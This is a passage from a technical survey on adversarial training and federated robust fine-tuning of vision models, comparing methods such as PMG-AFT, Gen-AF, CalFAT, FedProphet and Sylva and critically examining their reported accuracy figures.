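A version of RoLI that needs less computation trains the first classifier on unaltered images. The device needs to run each photograph through the frozen backbone only once, and can then train this classifier on the stored features. On Caltech256 with full fine-tuning, this version reached 52.9% robust accuracy, compared with 49.1% when starting from a random classifier and 55.4% for standard RoLI. On CIFAR-10, it was only 0.2 points better than starting from a random classifier.

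### Using one attack step instead of seven

Starting from a robust pre-trained model also makes it safer to train with FGSM, an attack that needs little compute. Networks trained from scratch on FGSM examples can suddenly lose their robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi found that this did not happen when they fine-tuned adversarially pre-trained transformers with FGSM at ε = 4/255 or 8/255.

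Fine-tuning Swin with FGSM instead of seven-step PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points at ε = 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255, averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods. FGSM took a quarter of the time and gave slightly higher benign accuracy. On the two datasets where Zhao and Bagchi used AutoAttack, FGSM and PGD differed by half a point or less, so FGSM's good results do not seem to come from a weak test.

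Training fewer weights made FGSM more stable. Full fine-tuning began to overfit at ε = 12/255, while Adapter remained stable at that value, BitFit at 16/255 and classifier-only training at 32/255. This stability is a better reason to use small adapters than the time they save, although Zhao and Bagchi did not test LoRA.

FGSM also makes RoLI more practical. On Stanford Dogs at ε = 4/255, using it in both stages cut the total time from 749 to 182 minutes, and robust accuracy stayed at 64.6%. At 8/255, the faster version lost 1.2 points of robust accuracy. Zhao and Bagchi report the highest robust accuracy they measured at any point in training, and a phone with little test data could easily fail to identify the best point. The stability results also depend on a robust base model, so a device with ordinary pre-trained weights can't rely on them.

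### Staying close to the pre-trained model

Adversarial fine-tuning on a narrow task can destroy general knowledge that the model gained in pre-training. This matters most for models such as CLIP, which can recognise classes they were never fine-tuned on. CLIP turns the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into lists of numbers, then picks the class whose list is most similar to the image's.

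Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and use it to restrain the new one. Their method, PMG-AFT, minimises

CE( p(x′), y ) + α · KL( p(x′) ‖ p₀(x′) ) + β · KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

Here x′ is the adversarial version of image x, and p and p₀ are the probabilities predicted by the tuned and original models. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term trains the model to classify the attacked image correctly. The second penalises differences between the tuned and original models' predictions on that image, and the third penalises differences between the tuned model's predictions on the attacked and unaltered images. Wang and colleagues set both α and β to 1.

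Each training step uses a PGD attack on the tuned model to alter an image. It then runs the altered image through both models and the unaltered image through the tuned model, and updates the tuned model's image encoder. The text encoder stays frozen.

The original model's answers to adversarial examples can be worth copying even though that model is easy to fool, because the attack targets the tuned model. As training moves the two models apart, the original should make fewer of the same mistakes. Even a wrong answer carries some information about which classes look alike.

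In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. TeCoA, an earlier method, uses only the first term of the loss. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets with ε = 1/255.

| Model | Benign | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.0% | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8% | 13.8% | – |
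| TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% | 10.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7% | 32.0% | 17.9% |

Adding to TeCoA the second term, which uses the frozen copy, raised benign accuracy by 11.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. Adding the third term, a consistency penalty that resembles the one in TRADES, raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points but lowered benign accuracy by 2.6. The frozen copy therefore mainly protects benign accuracy, while the consistency penalty provides most of the extra robustness.

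PMG-AFT did better than TeCoA on average, but about a third of that gain came from one dataset, CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, the only dataset used for training, PMG-AFT had 14.8% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 19.3% for TeCoA. TeCoA also did better under AutoAttack. When personalising a model, a user who cares only about the task in their own data might therefore be better off without the frozen copy, but one who expects new kinds of images would benefit from it.

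Wang and colleagues' method took 849 seconds per pass over the training data, compared with 551 for TeCoA and 234 for ordinary fine-tuning. The device also has to keep a copy of the original image encoder in memory. Wang and colleagues trained the full encoder, but a device using LoRA could avoid most of this extra memory by switching the adapter off to recover the original model.

### Training for robustness, then retuning some layers

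The public base model can help an attacker, as Ban and Dong showed with pre-trained adversarial perturbations (PAPs). *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence against this kind of attack. Zhou, Li and colleagues are a different group from the developers of REOM.

They first tested simpler defences on a traffic-sign model built from a public ResNet18 backbone. Blurring, compressing or otherwise degrading the input could not stop the attacks without ruining accuracy. Pruning helped only slightly until it removed at least 60% of the weights, which cut benign accuracy by nearly 30 points. When they adversarially trained only the classifier, the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average, because the backbone was still the one the attacker had downloaded. Hua and colleagues got good results from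 training only the classifier, but their backbone was already robust.

Gen-AF, the defence that Zhou and colleagues propose, has two stages. In stage one, it trains the whole network on adversarial examples, with a low learning rate for the backbone and a normal one for the classifier. The loss is

CE( p(x′), y ) + λ · R

R measures how far the attack changes the relations between images. For each pair of images i and j in a batch, the method computes a similarity wᵢⱼ from the features of the unaltered images and vᵢⱼ from those of the attacked images. It then adds up

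wᵢⱼ · log( wᵢⱼ / vᵢⱼ ) + (1 − wᵢⱼ) · log( (1 − wᵢⱼ) / (1 − vᵢⱼ) )

over all pairs. Each term is zero when the two similarities agree. Two pictures of cats should therefore stay close together, and far from a picture of a lorry, even under attack.

Stage two tries to recover benign accuracy. For each layer, Gen-AF searches for the small change to that layer's weights that raises the adversarial loss most:

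sensitivity of layer i = max over small Δθᵢ of L_adv(θ + Δθᵢ) − L_adv(θ)

The limit on Δθᵢ is a fixed fraction of the size of the layer's weights. A layer with low sensitivity can change without much damage to robustness, so Gen-AF fine-tunes the k least sensitive layers on unaltered images and freezes the rest.

Zhou and colleagues tested ten pre-trained backbones on six datasets against five universal attacks, which add the same pattern to every image. With backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against PAP averaged about 75%. It was at least 96% for every backbone on traffic signs, but ranged from 14% to 86% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. A developer would need to test the method on their own base model and task before relying on it.

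Some of these figures are also hard to interpret. For one backbone on the 20-class subset, Gen-AF's robust accuracy against an older universal attack was 84%, but the ordinarily trained model's benign accuracy was only 61%. Gen-AF may have greatly improved benign accuracy, or the two percentages may have different denominators.

The attacks use patterns prepared on the public backbone, so the results cover a grey-box attacker but not one who has copied the personal weights. The algorithm, as Zhou and colleagues print it, generates its PGD examples only once, before stage one. This makes training much faster because it avoids K extra passes per batch. But the examples target an early version of the model, and a white-box attacker would compute new ones against the final version. Gen-AF is therefore closer to a low-compute defence against prepared patterns than to standard adversarial training.

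### Adversarial adapters and prompts

Newer methods put the robust part of the model into a small adapter. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie et al., 2025) applies this to CLIP with AdvCLIP-LoRA, which keeps the usual adversarial training loss but updates only the LoRA matrices A and B. The algorithm as written carries the perturbation δ over from one batch to the next and averages its gradient over the batch, so it learns one perturbation for all images instead of a separate one for each. The method provably approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, but the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in δ, which is generally not true of deep networks.

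The experiments use very few images, which makes them unusually relevant to personalisation. The table shows ImageNet results for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The adversarial version, which uses ten perturbation updates for each weight update, is the most robust one tested.

| Images per class | LoRA, benign | LoRA, PGD | Adversarial LoRA, benign | Adversarial LoRA, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
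| 1 | 70.2% | 4.7% | 42.9% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 71.5% | 5.1% | 65.9% | 45.1% |
| 16 | 73.4% | 5.5% | 67.0% | 57.6% |

With 16 images per class, the adapter raised robust accuracy by 52 points and lowered benign accuracy by 6. With one image per class, it raised robust accuracy by only 18 points and lowered benign accuracy by 27. Results were even worse on the Flowers dataset, where training with one image per class lowered benign accuracy from 82.5% to 54.0% and raised robust accuracy only from 3.2% to 10.8%.

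The absolute robust accuracies are doubtful. In several cases the models were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, for instance 82.0% against 71.7% on pet photographs with four images per class. PGD should be the stronger attack at the same ε, so it may have been badly tuned, or the two attacks may have had different perturbation limits. An evaluation with AutoAttack would show how much of the gain is real.

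Other designs use adapters in different places. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) describes applying LoRA to the projection head, a small final part on top of a frozen encoder for images or other inputs. *Elytra* (2025) trains a rank-16 adapter on adversarial examples while keeping all the fine-tuned weights frozen, then uses the adapter as a security patch for the existing model. A developer could send such a patch to many devices as a small file, but would need to check that it worked on every model if users had personalised theirs differently.

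Prompt tuning is lighter still because it trains only a few extra input vectors for the image or text. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe two adversarial versions: APT, which trains text prompts on adversarial images, and FAP, which trains both image and text prompts and balances benign against adversarial features. They report that these methods reduce benign accuracy, sometimes to below that of the original CLIP.

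Image prompts also did poorly on CLIP in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With the PMG-AFT loss, the prompts reached 36.0% benign and 22.7% robust accuracy, well below training the full image encoder. On Hua and colleagues' robust Swin base, prompts averaged 78.1% benign and 43.1% robust accuracy, slightly better than LoRA with a random classifier. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a few trained vectors can adapt a model that is already robust and can't make a fragile one robust.

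The main advantage of prompts on a phone is that the personalised part of the model is tiny. They don't make training much faster, because the attack still has to run through the whole network.

### Classes that one user rarely sees

None of these methods can supply examples that the user doesn't have. Suppose a driver's 200 labelled pictures show 120 cars, 78 pedestrians and only two temporary road signs. PGD can make a new adversarial version of each sign picture in every pass, but these versions all stay within ε of the same two photographs. The model learns little about how a sign looks from another angle or in rain, and nothing about kinds of sign missing from the pictures. A central reason Qi and colleagues give for not training on one device alone is that local adversarial training works on common classes but fails on rare or unseen ones.

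Overall robust accuracy can hide the problem. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under attack on the 198 common pictures and 10% on signs, the average weighted by the driver's own pictures is 59.5%, but an attacker can choose to target the signs. The device can't measure the weakness because two pictures of signs are too few for training, so it has none to spare for testing.

A robust base helps with classes that resemble those in its pre-training data, and PMG-AFT preserves some robustness on datasets that the device never trained on. But PMG-AFT averaged only 18% accuracy under AutoAttack, even at an ε of one step on the pixel scale. Other drivers may have hundreds of pictures of the signs missing from this driver's data, and federated training can use them.

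## Federated adversarial training of one shared model

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, describe their study of federated adversarial training as the first of its kind. Their algorithm adds an attack to each client's share of federated averaging:

1. The server sends the current weights to the clients taking part in the round.
2. Each client runs PGD against its own copy of the model to alter some of the images in a batch.
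3. The client updates its copy on the altered and unaltered images together, then moves on to the next batch.
4. The client uploads its weights, and the server averages them into the next shared model.

If the client attacks K of the N images in a batch, it minimises

L(θ, x₁′, y₁) + … + L(θ, x_K′, y_K) + L(θ, x_K₊₁, y_K₊₁) + … + L(θ, x_N, y_N)

*SAFE* (2026), a design for brain–computer interfaces, replaces PGD with single-step FGSM to reduce computation on weak devices. This risks catastrophic overfitting if the model doesn't start from robust weights.

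With CIFAR-10 split equally among 51 clients and K/N = 0.5, the shared model reached 70.3% benign and 35.6% robust accuracy. Central training on the same data reached 75.2% and 38.6%, so splitting the data among clients reduced accuracy only slightly.

Zizzo and colleagues then tried a more realistic dataset of handwritten characters from 3,500 users, with 62 classes and only three clients training per round. Training did not converge when clients attacked half or all of their images from the start. It converged when they attacked 10% of their images for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the remaining 2,300. The shared model had 72.3% benign and 33.7% robust accuracy, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% for central training.

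The reported robust accuracy for this dataset is too high. It fell by 10–20% under a longer attack with 40 random restarts, and Zizzo and colleagues had not found out why. They also chose the warm-up schedule by testing several, which is difficult for a real server that holds no user data.

### Why the clients' copies drift apart

Suppose two phones learn to tell cats from dogs by a single feature z, which averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs with a standard deviation of 1. Phone A's photographs are 90% cats and phone B's are 90% dogs. The best estimate of the log-odds that a picture shows a cat is

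2z + log(share of cats / share of dogs)

This is 2z + 2.2 on phone A and 2z − 2.2 on phone B. Phone A therefore labels a picture "cat" when z is above −1.1, and phone B when z is above +1.1. The phones learn different labels for the same picture when z is between these thresholds, even though cats look the same on both.

If both phones train against an attacker who can move z by 0.5, the attack brings the averages to +0.5 and −0.5. The feature is then half as informative, and the log-odds become z + 2.2 and z − 2.2. The boundaries move to −2.2 and +2.2, twice as far apart as before. Phone A now recognises 12% of unaltered dogs, down from 46%, because it relies less on the picture and more on its own class mix.

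Averaging the two models puts the boundary back at zero, but only because the example is linear and symmetrical. In a deep network, training on each phone changes weights in many layers, and a model with the averaged weights may not produce the average of the two models' outputs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) suspect the same mechanism in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, but the size of the effect is unclear from their measurements. When the clients' data became skewed, benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 18 points with ordinary training. With PGD training, it fell by 43 points in one table and 11 in another, perhaps because the degree of skew differed.

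### Correcting for each client's class mix

In the example, the harmful part of each phone's answer is the term of ±2.2, which the phone can compute by counting its labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, add such a term to the model's scores during training so that the network doesn't have to learn it. Client i minimises

−log softmax_y( f(x′) + log πᵢ )

where f(x′) holds the scores for all classes, πᵢ holds each class's share of the client's data plus a small constant, and softmax_y is the resulting probability of the correct class y. Phone A adds log 0.9 to its cat score and log 0.1 to its dog score, a difference of 2.2. The network itself then needs to learn only the part that depends on z, which is the same on both phones. After training, the software leaves out the correction.

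The client also uses the corrected scores to generate its adversarial examples. It chooses the change to the image that moves the corrected prediction furthest from the prediction on the unaltered image.

Chen and colleagues prove that the clients' weights converge to the same values as their data grow, if each class looks the same on every client. Data on real phones often don't meet that condition. The proof also assumes a single best set of weights, but deep networks usually have many.

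The table compares CalFAT with plain averaging (FedAvg with ordinary PGD training on each client). The clients' class mixes are highly skewed (Dirichlet parameter 0.1), and ε is 8/255.

| Dataset and clients | Method | Benign | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 clients | Plain averaging | 47.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 clients | CalFAT | 64.7% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
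| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | Plain averaging | 23.9% | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | CalFAT | 40.7% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| SVHN, 5 clients | Plain averaging | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| SVHN, 5 clients | CalFAT | 84.2% | 41.7% | 32.6% |

CalFAT clearly improves benign accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it adds almost no robustness, raising accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.4 points. The paper also reports AutoAttack accuracies of both 25.7% and 20.4% for what seems to be the same CalFAT setting, a discrepancy larger than the gain. On SVHN, CalFAT has a large lead over plain averaging, but that baseline had probably collapsed, since it scored about what a model would get by always predicting the most common digit. CalFAT's lead over a federated version of TRADES was about two points under AutoAttack.

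Chen and colleagues used five clients by default because they had institutions with powerful computers in mind. Their experiments with 100 clients are closer to a network of phones, and in those CalFAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

### Weighting images by how long they withstand an attack

DBFAT, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, concentrates on images near the decision boundary. The client counts dᵢ, the number of PGD steps it takes to make the model misclassify image i, and gives the image a weight of

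ρᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / (d₁ + … + d_m)

in a batch of m images. Three images that give way after 1, 3 and 6 steps get weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The loss for each image is

ρ · CE( p(x′), y ) + β · KL( p(x′) ‖ p_shared(x) )

where p_shared(x) is the shared model's prediction on the unaltered image. This second term holds the client's copy near the shared model, much as the frozen original does in PMG-AFT.

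On skewed CIFAR-10 data, DBFAT had 52.2% benign accuracy, 27.0% under PGD and 21.2% under AutoAttack. Plain averaging had 15.3%, 13.0% and 8.6%, but this baseline looks unusually weak, since it has 46.8% benign accuracy on skewed data elsewhere in the paper. The comparison is safer on evenly split data, where DBFAT raised benign accuracy from 58.8% to 72.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.1% to 24.3%, so, like CalFAT, it mainly recovers benign accuracy.

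The weights as printed are nearly equal, so they can hardly explain these gains. In a batch of 64 images that withstand five attack steps on average, an image that fails after one step gets a weight of 0.997 and one that withstands ten gets 0.969. Yet when Zhang and colleagues removed the weighting, benign accuracy fell by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.9, more than when they removed the pull towards the shared model. Their code may scale the weights differently from the printed version. In Chen and colleagues' tests, another reweighting method, GAIRAT, improved on plain averaging by only 1.5 points in benign accuracy and 0.5 points in accuracy under PGD.

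### Lending robustness to weaker devices

CalFAT and DBFAT require every client to run PGD. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces FedRBN, in which powerful devices do the adversarial training and share the resulting robustness with weaker ones. FedRBN uses batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from their inputs and divide by a standard deviation, both measured over the training data.

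Adversarial images produce different means and deviations inside the network, so each strong device keeps one set for unaltered images and another for attacked ones. A weak device never makes adversarial images and has no second set. The server estimates its missing mean from the strong devices j as

μ̂ = α₁μ₁ + α₂μ₂ + …

and does the same for the variance. The weight αⱼ is larger when device j's statistics for unaltered images resemble the weak device's. (The printed formula divides by the number of strong devices as well, which would shrink the estimate, since the weights already add up to one.)

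The weak device freezes the statistics it receives. It runs each unaltered image through the network twice, once with each set of statistics, and trains on the average of the two losses. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but far less than seven-step PGD.

Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on digits from five visually different sources, divided among 50 clients. When only six clients trained adversarially, FedRBN had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under PGD and 48.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.9% and 32.9% for federated averaging. Benign accuracy was about 86% for both methods. When all 50 clients trained adversarially, FedRBN reached 62.0% under PGD, so adversarial training on six clients gave most of the benefit.

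The result did not hold on a harder task. In a later comparison on Caltech256 by another group, FedRBN had 78% benign accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The clients' data differed in classes rather than visual style, and most clients lacked the resources for adversarial training. FedRBN also can't be used directly on standard vision transformers such as ViT-B, because their normalisation layers compute statistics for every input and store none that a server could pass on.

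### Networks that do not fit in memory

A device without enough memory for the whole model can move parts of it to storage and back, but PGD needs many passes per batch, and each pass repeats the transfers. A smaller network avoids the transfers but is less accurate. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, after federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network one-fifth the size in memory had 66.6% benign accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the large one.

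Their method instead splits the large network into seven modules and trains them in order. The client passes an image through the finished modules, which stay frozen, and attacks the features that enter module m instead of the image itself. A temporary linear classifier with weights W and b turns the module's output z into labels, and the client minimises

max over allowed δ of [ CE( Wz + b, y ) + (μ/2) · ‖z‖² ]

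where δ is the change to the module's input. The squared term limits how far an attack can move z. If no attack can move the output of any module further than the next module has learned to withstand, the whole chain resists the original attack on the image.

Training against that full limit was unstable, so the server uses a fraction of the average change it observes. It adjusts this fraction whenever the ratio of benign to robust accuracy differs by more than 5% from the previous module's. The method therefore has no formal guarantee in practice. Stronger devices train several modules together, as long as they finish no later than the slowest device.

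The table gives benign accuracy followed by accuracy under 20-step PGD, for 100 simulated clients. In FedRolex, each client trains a slice of the shared network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 79.7% / 56.8% | 46.6% / 19.8% |
| FedRolex | 67.1% / 54.1% | 30.2% / 11.8% |
| FedProphet, balanced mix of devices | 77.8% / 59.2% | 45.0% / 19.7% |
| FedProphet, mostly weaker devices | 76.5% / 59.5% | 43.4% / 14.9% |
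| FedProphet, one module per device | 71.7% / 57.2% | 14.7% / 7.9% |

FedProphet reduced the memory requirement from 302 to 60 MB on CIFAR-10 and from 1,130 to 224 MB on Caltech256. Training took between about one-eleventh and half as long as training with transfers to storage. FedProphet lost little accuracy with a balanced mix of devices, but this depended on the stronger devices. When every device trained one module at a time, robust accuracy on Caltech256 was lower than with FedRolex (last row).

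Other methods that train a network part by part are designed for ordinary training. *Breaking the Memory Wall for Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Progressive Training* (2024) freezes each block once it has converged, then trains the next. *Bridging Memory Gaps* (2024) also trains by blocks and reports up to 50.4% lower peak memory. In *Energy and Memory-Efficient Federated Learning With Ordered Layer Freezing* (2025), devices train only the top layers, so gradients don't have to pass back through the rest. An attack on the image would need those gradients, so adversarial training would probably lose much of that saving. FedProphet avoids this problem by attacking features inside the network.

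### Sharing prompts instead of weights

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) applies the basic algorithm to vision transformers trained on skewed data and compares ways of combining the clients' updates. For a large pre-trained model such as CLIP, clients can freeze the network and share only trained prompts. Sixteen prompt vectors of 512 numbers each take about 33 KB, compared with 340 MB for the weights of ViT-B.

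*FedAPT* (2025) combines this with adversarial training for clients that have no classes in common. Each client can train against only some of the attacks that the shared model will face. For example, training on a phone that has only photos of cats and dogs teaches the model to resist changes that make it mistake a cat for a dog, but not changes that make it mistake a cat for a lorry, a class found only on another phone.

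The baselines in FedAPT's tests show that prompts alone may provide little robustness. Averaged over 15 datasets, APT kept 16.9% accuracy under PGD and 5.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which in its usual form directly targets the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. A variant, APT-V, kept 21.2% and 6.9%. Testing with PGD alone would considerably overstate the robustness of federated prompts.

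### Clients that send false updates

Filters against Byzantine clients can preserve most benign accuracy while robust accuracy falls sharply. Zizzo and colleagues tested three filters on handwritten digits with 51 clients. One of them, the trimmed mean, averages only the values closest to the median for each weight. With this filter and 24 Byzantine clients, benign accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.0%, while robust accuracy fell from 92.8% to 46.2%. Robust accuracy was 79.0% with Bulyan, which also discards whole updates that lie far from the others, but only 12 clients were Byzantine in that test.

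Krum, the third filter, accepts the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. The attackers submitted a model whose gradients made standard PGD ineffective, so its robust accuracy appeared to be 82.0%. When Zizzo and colleagues rescaled the model's scores before computing the gradients, the measured robust accuracy fell to 0.3%. A server that tests its shared model only with standard PGD could therefore distribute a model with almost no robustness.

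### Users whom the average hides

A shared model can be much more robust on some classes than on others, so a user's protection depends on what they photograph. Chen and colleagues tested five clients' CalFAT models class by class, after each client had trained the same starting model for one pass over its own data. Averaged over the clients, robust accuracy was 27% across all ten classes, but 8% for cats and 45% for ships. The tested models were lightly personalised copies, so the shared model's own figures may differ.

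The same results show that correcting for the class mix can work against personalisation. On one client, the copy trained with GAIRAT recognised 99.7% of unaltered trucks and no cats, while the copy trained with CalFAT, which makes the correction, recognised 46.9% of trucks and 28.8% of cats. For a user whose images are 90% trucks and 10% cats, the GAIRAT copy would be right 90% of the time and the CalFAT copy 45%. CalFAT scores better in the paper because the test weights every class equally. Neither copy offers real protection against an attacker who chooses cats, since robust accuracy on them is 0% for GAIRAT and 1% for CalFAT.

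The per-class numbers are rough. One class has 77.5% accuracy without an attack and 97.6% under PGD, but a working attack should not raise the same model's accuracy. Averaged over all classes, the worst client's robust accuracy was 11.6% with GAIRAT and 24.4% with CalFAT, but these averages don't measure how well either model performs on that client's own mix of photographs.

Zizzo and colleagues tested the handwriting model on each user's own data. Users with lower benign accuracy tended to have lower robust accuracy too. The reported average weights users by their number of test images, so users with little data influence it least.

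Personalisation is one possible remedy. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) found that resistance to poisoned updates and uniform performance across devices trade off against each other when users' data differ, and that personal models reduce this trade-off. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) reports that personalising a federated model improved its certified (mathematically guaranteed) robustness to rotated or shifted images, even when the federated stage had prepared the model for a different kind of distortion. Neither result covers small changes to individual pixels, and ordinary fine-tuning on one user's images can make a model more vulnerable to those changes.

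## Sylva and Lorica: a shared adapter with a personal classifier

Sylva and its successor Lorica combine federated adversarial training with personalisation. The clients jointly train one adapter, which should make the backbone's features hard to disturb, and each client keeps a classifier trained only on its own data. In a second phase, each client retrains a few layers on unaltered images to recover some benign accuracy. Qi, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe *Sylva* as the first method of its kind for pre-trained models. pFedDef had already combined personalisation with federated adversarial training, but without adapters.

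### Who trains the model and who uses it

Sylva's threat model has the same white-box and grey-box attackers as Lorica's. These attackers target the finished model and can't interfere with training. Qi and colleagues justify this by assuming that well-protected vehicles collect the data and train the model, while less secure vehicles in similar surroundings, such as the same region, only run it.

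The resulting model is personalised to a group of cars rather than one driver. This eases the data shortage, because a few dedicated vehicles could collect far more pictures of temporary road signs than one driver would. But all the ordinary cars in a region then have the same weights, which an attacker can extract from their own car, so Sylva needs to withstand white-box attacks even if nobody can read the victim's files.

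Sylva's assumption that the training devices are secure doesn't fit phones well. A phone maker has no secure phones with photos like a particular owner's, so the owner's phone would have to do the training, and Sylva's threat model treats that phone as insecure. Qi and colleagues leave malicious clients in training to future work. Lorica includes Byzantine clients in its threat model and uses a filter on the server to exclude their updates.

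### Sharing the adapter and keeping the classifier

Each round of Sylva's first phase has four steps:

1. The server sends the current LoRA matrices to every client. The client adds them to its frozen pre-trained backbone and puts its own classifier on top.
2. The client alters its images with PGD and trains the adapter and the classifier for five passes over its data.
3. The client uploads the adapter and keeps the classifier.
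4. The server computes a weighted average of the adapters, which becomes the shared adapter for the next round.

The main experiments ran for 50 rounds, or 30 with the small ViT-T, so a client made up to 250 passes over its data. For ViT-B, the adapter takes about 8 MB at 32 bits per weight, compared with 340 MB for the whole network. Lorica uses LoRA-FA, which halves the size of the adapter upload.

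Keeping the classifier private can help because cats may look the same in two phones' data but be more common in one. CalFAT leaves class frequencies out of the finished model, whereas Sylva's classifier can store each phone's frequencies in its offsets, and averaging never removes them. The shared adapter can then mainly learn what the phones' data have in common.

The separation is only partial. Each client trains its adapter together with its classifier, so the gradients that reach the adapter still depend on the mix of classes in that client's data.

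Qi and colleagues compared sharing only the adapter with sharing all the trained weights, using two simulated clients, three sizes of vision transformer and three datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. After 15 rounds, sharing only the adapter gave higher benign and robust accuracy on average. The test suits personal classifiers, since each client's test images had the same class mix as its training images. A shared classifier might do better if the mix changed after training, as it could for a driver who moved from a city to the mountains.

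A shared adapter also gives an attacker who takes part in training nearly all of another client's model. With ViT-B and ten classes, the attacker lacks only the 7,690 parameters in the victim's classifier and any changes made in the second phase. An attack such as PAP, which disturbs the backbone's features, doesn't need the classifier. Testing against white-box attackers covers this case in principle, because an attacker with all the weights can do at least as much.

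Clients can average their adapters only if they have the same base model. A matrix made for ViT-B's 768 features does not fit ViT-T, which has 192. Qi and colleagues note that vehicles stay in use for about 18 years, so a fleet will contain hardware of very different ages. They suggest adapting the method to models of different sizes but have not done so. Without that, a manufacturer would have to either choose a model that its oldest cars can run or train a separate adapter for each generation of hardware.

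### Giving unusual adapters less weight

Clients with unusual data can change the shared adapter in ways that don't help other clients. To see how much adapters differ, Qi and colleagues trained 15 clients locally for ten passes and reduced each client's LoRA weights to three numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Some adapters lay far from the rest, and leaving them out of the average improved both benign and robust accuracy, but it also discarded anything only those clients had learned.

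Sylva therefore keeps every adapter and gives the isolated ones less weight. The server writes each adapter as one long list of numbers and finds the five other adapters closest to it. If their distances are d₁ to d₅, the client's score is

s = exp(−d₁/σ²) + … + exp(−d₅/σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The server multiplies the score by the client's number of training examples, and the result determines the client's share of the average.

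Suppose σ² = 1 and two clients have the same number of examples. The first client's five neighbours are each at a distance of 1, so its score is 1.84. The second client's are each at a distance of 3, so its score is 0.25 and its adapter gets about one-seventh as much weight as the first's. With σ² = 10, the first client's adapter would get only 1.2 times as much weight as the second's. The choice of σ determines whether the method gives unusual clients very little weight or hardly differs from plain averaging. Qi and colleagues list values for the other settings but none for σ.

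The method is named after the ball tree, a data structure that sorts points into nested spheres so that a search for neighbours can skip spheres that are too far away. The tree affects the speed of the search but not the weights. With 15 clients there are only 105 distances to compute, so a faster search would matter only in a much larger system. Even there the tree might not help, because ball trees tend to lose their advantage when points have very many dimensions, and an adapter for ViT-B has about two million.

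Sylva's weighting gives high scores to clients whose adapters are close to many others, so it protects poorly against clients that cooperate in an attack. If six of 15 clients upload identical harmful adapters, each has five neighbours at distance zero and gets a score of 5. If the nine honest clients score 1.84 each and all clients have the same number of examples, the attackers control 64% of the average, compared with 40% under plain averaging. Sylva assumes this does not happen, but anyone who uses its weighting with untrusted clients would need another defence.

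### Averaging two matrices separately

Sylva's averaging has another weakness, shared by many forms of federated LoRA. The server averages the clients' A and B matrices separately, but each client's model depends on the product of its two matrices. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (Gupta, Shanker and Sethi, 2026) analyses the error this causes.

For example, suppose B and A are single numbers. One client has B = 1 and A = 3, and another has B = 3 and A = 1, so both have learned the same correction, B × A = 3. The averages are B = 2 and A = 2, which give a shared correction of 4 instead of 3. Multiplying the averages is the same as averaging all four possible pairings (1 × 3, 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 1). The middle two pair one client's B with the other client's A, which were never trained together.

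In Sylva the error should be smaller than this example suggests, because all clients begin a round with the same A and B. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the changes that client i makes during the round, and pᵢ its share of the average. The difference between the average correction and the correction that the server produces is then

Σ pᵢ bᵢaᵢ − (Σ pᵢbᵢ)(Σ pᵢaᵢ)

This is zero if all clients make the same changes, and small if the changes are small. It can grow when clients train for a long time between rounds or have very different data.

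LoRA-FA removes the error, because every aᵢ is zero when A stays frozen. So does FFA-LoRA, a federated method that also freezes one of the matrices. FLoRA, an alternative that Gupta and colleagues describe, keeps both matrices trainable and stacks the clients' adapters instead of averaging them. This reproduces the average correction exactly, but takes much more communication and passes on each client's individual update.

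Freezing A also makes Lorica's distances easier to interpret. Two LoRA adapters can contain different matrices and still produce the same correction, as in the example above. When two adapters share a frozen A, different B matrices normally produce different corrections.

### Weighting rare classes

A client may have hundreds of pictures of one class and a handful of another. Both methods therefore weight the training loss by class. A class with n images on the client gets a weight of

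(1 − γ) / (1 − γⁿ)

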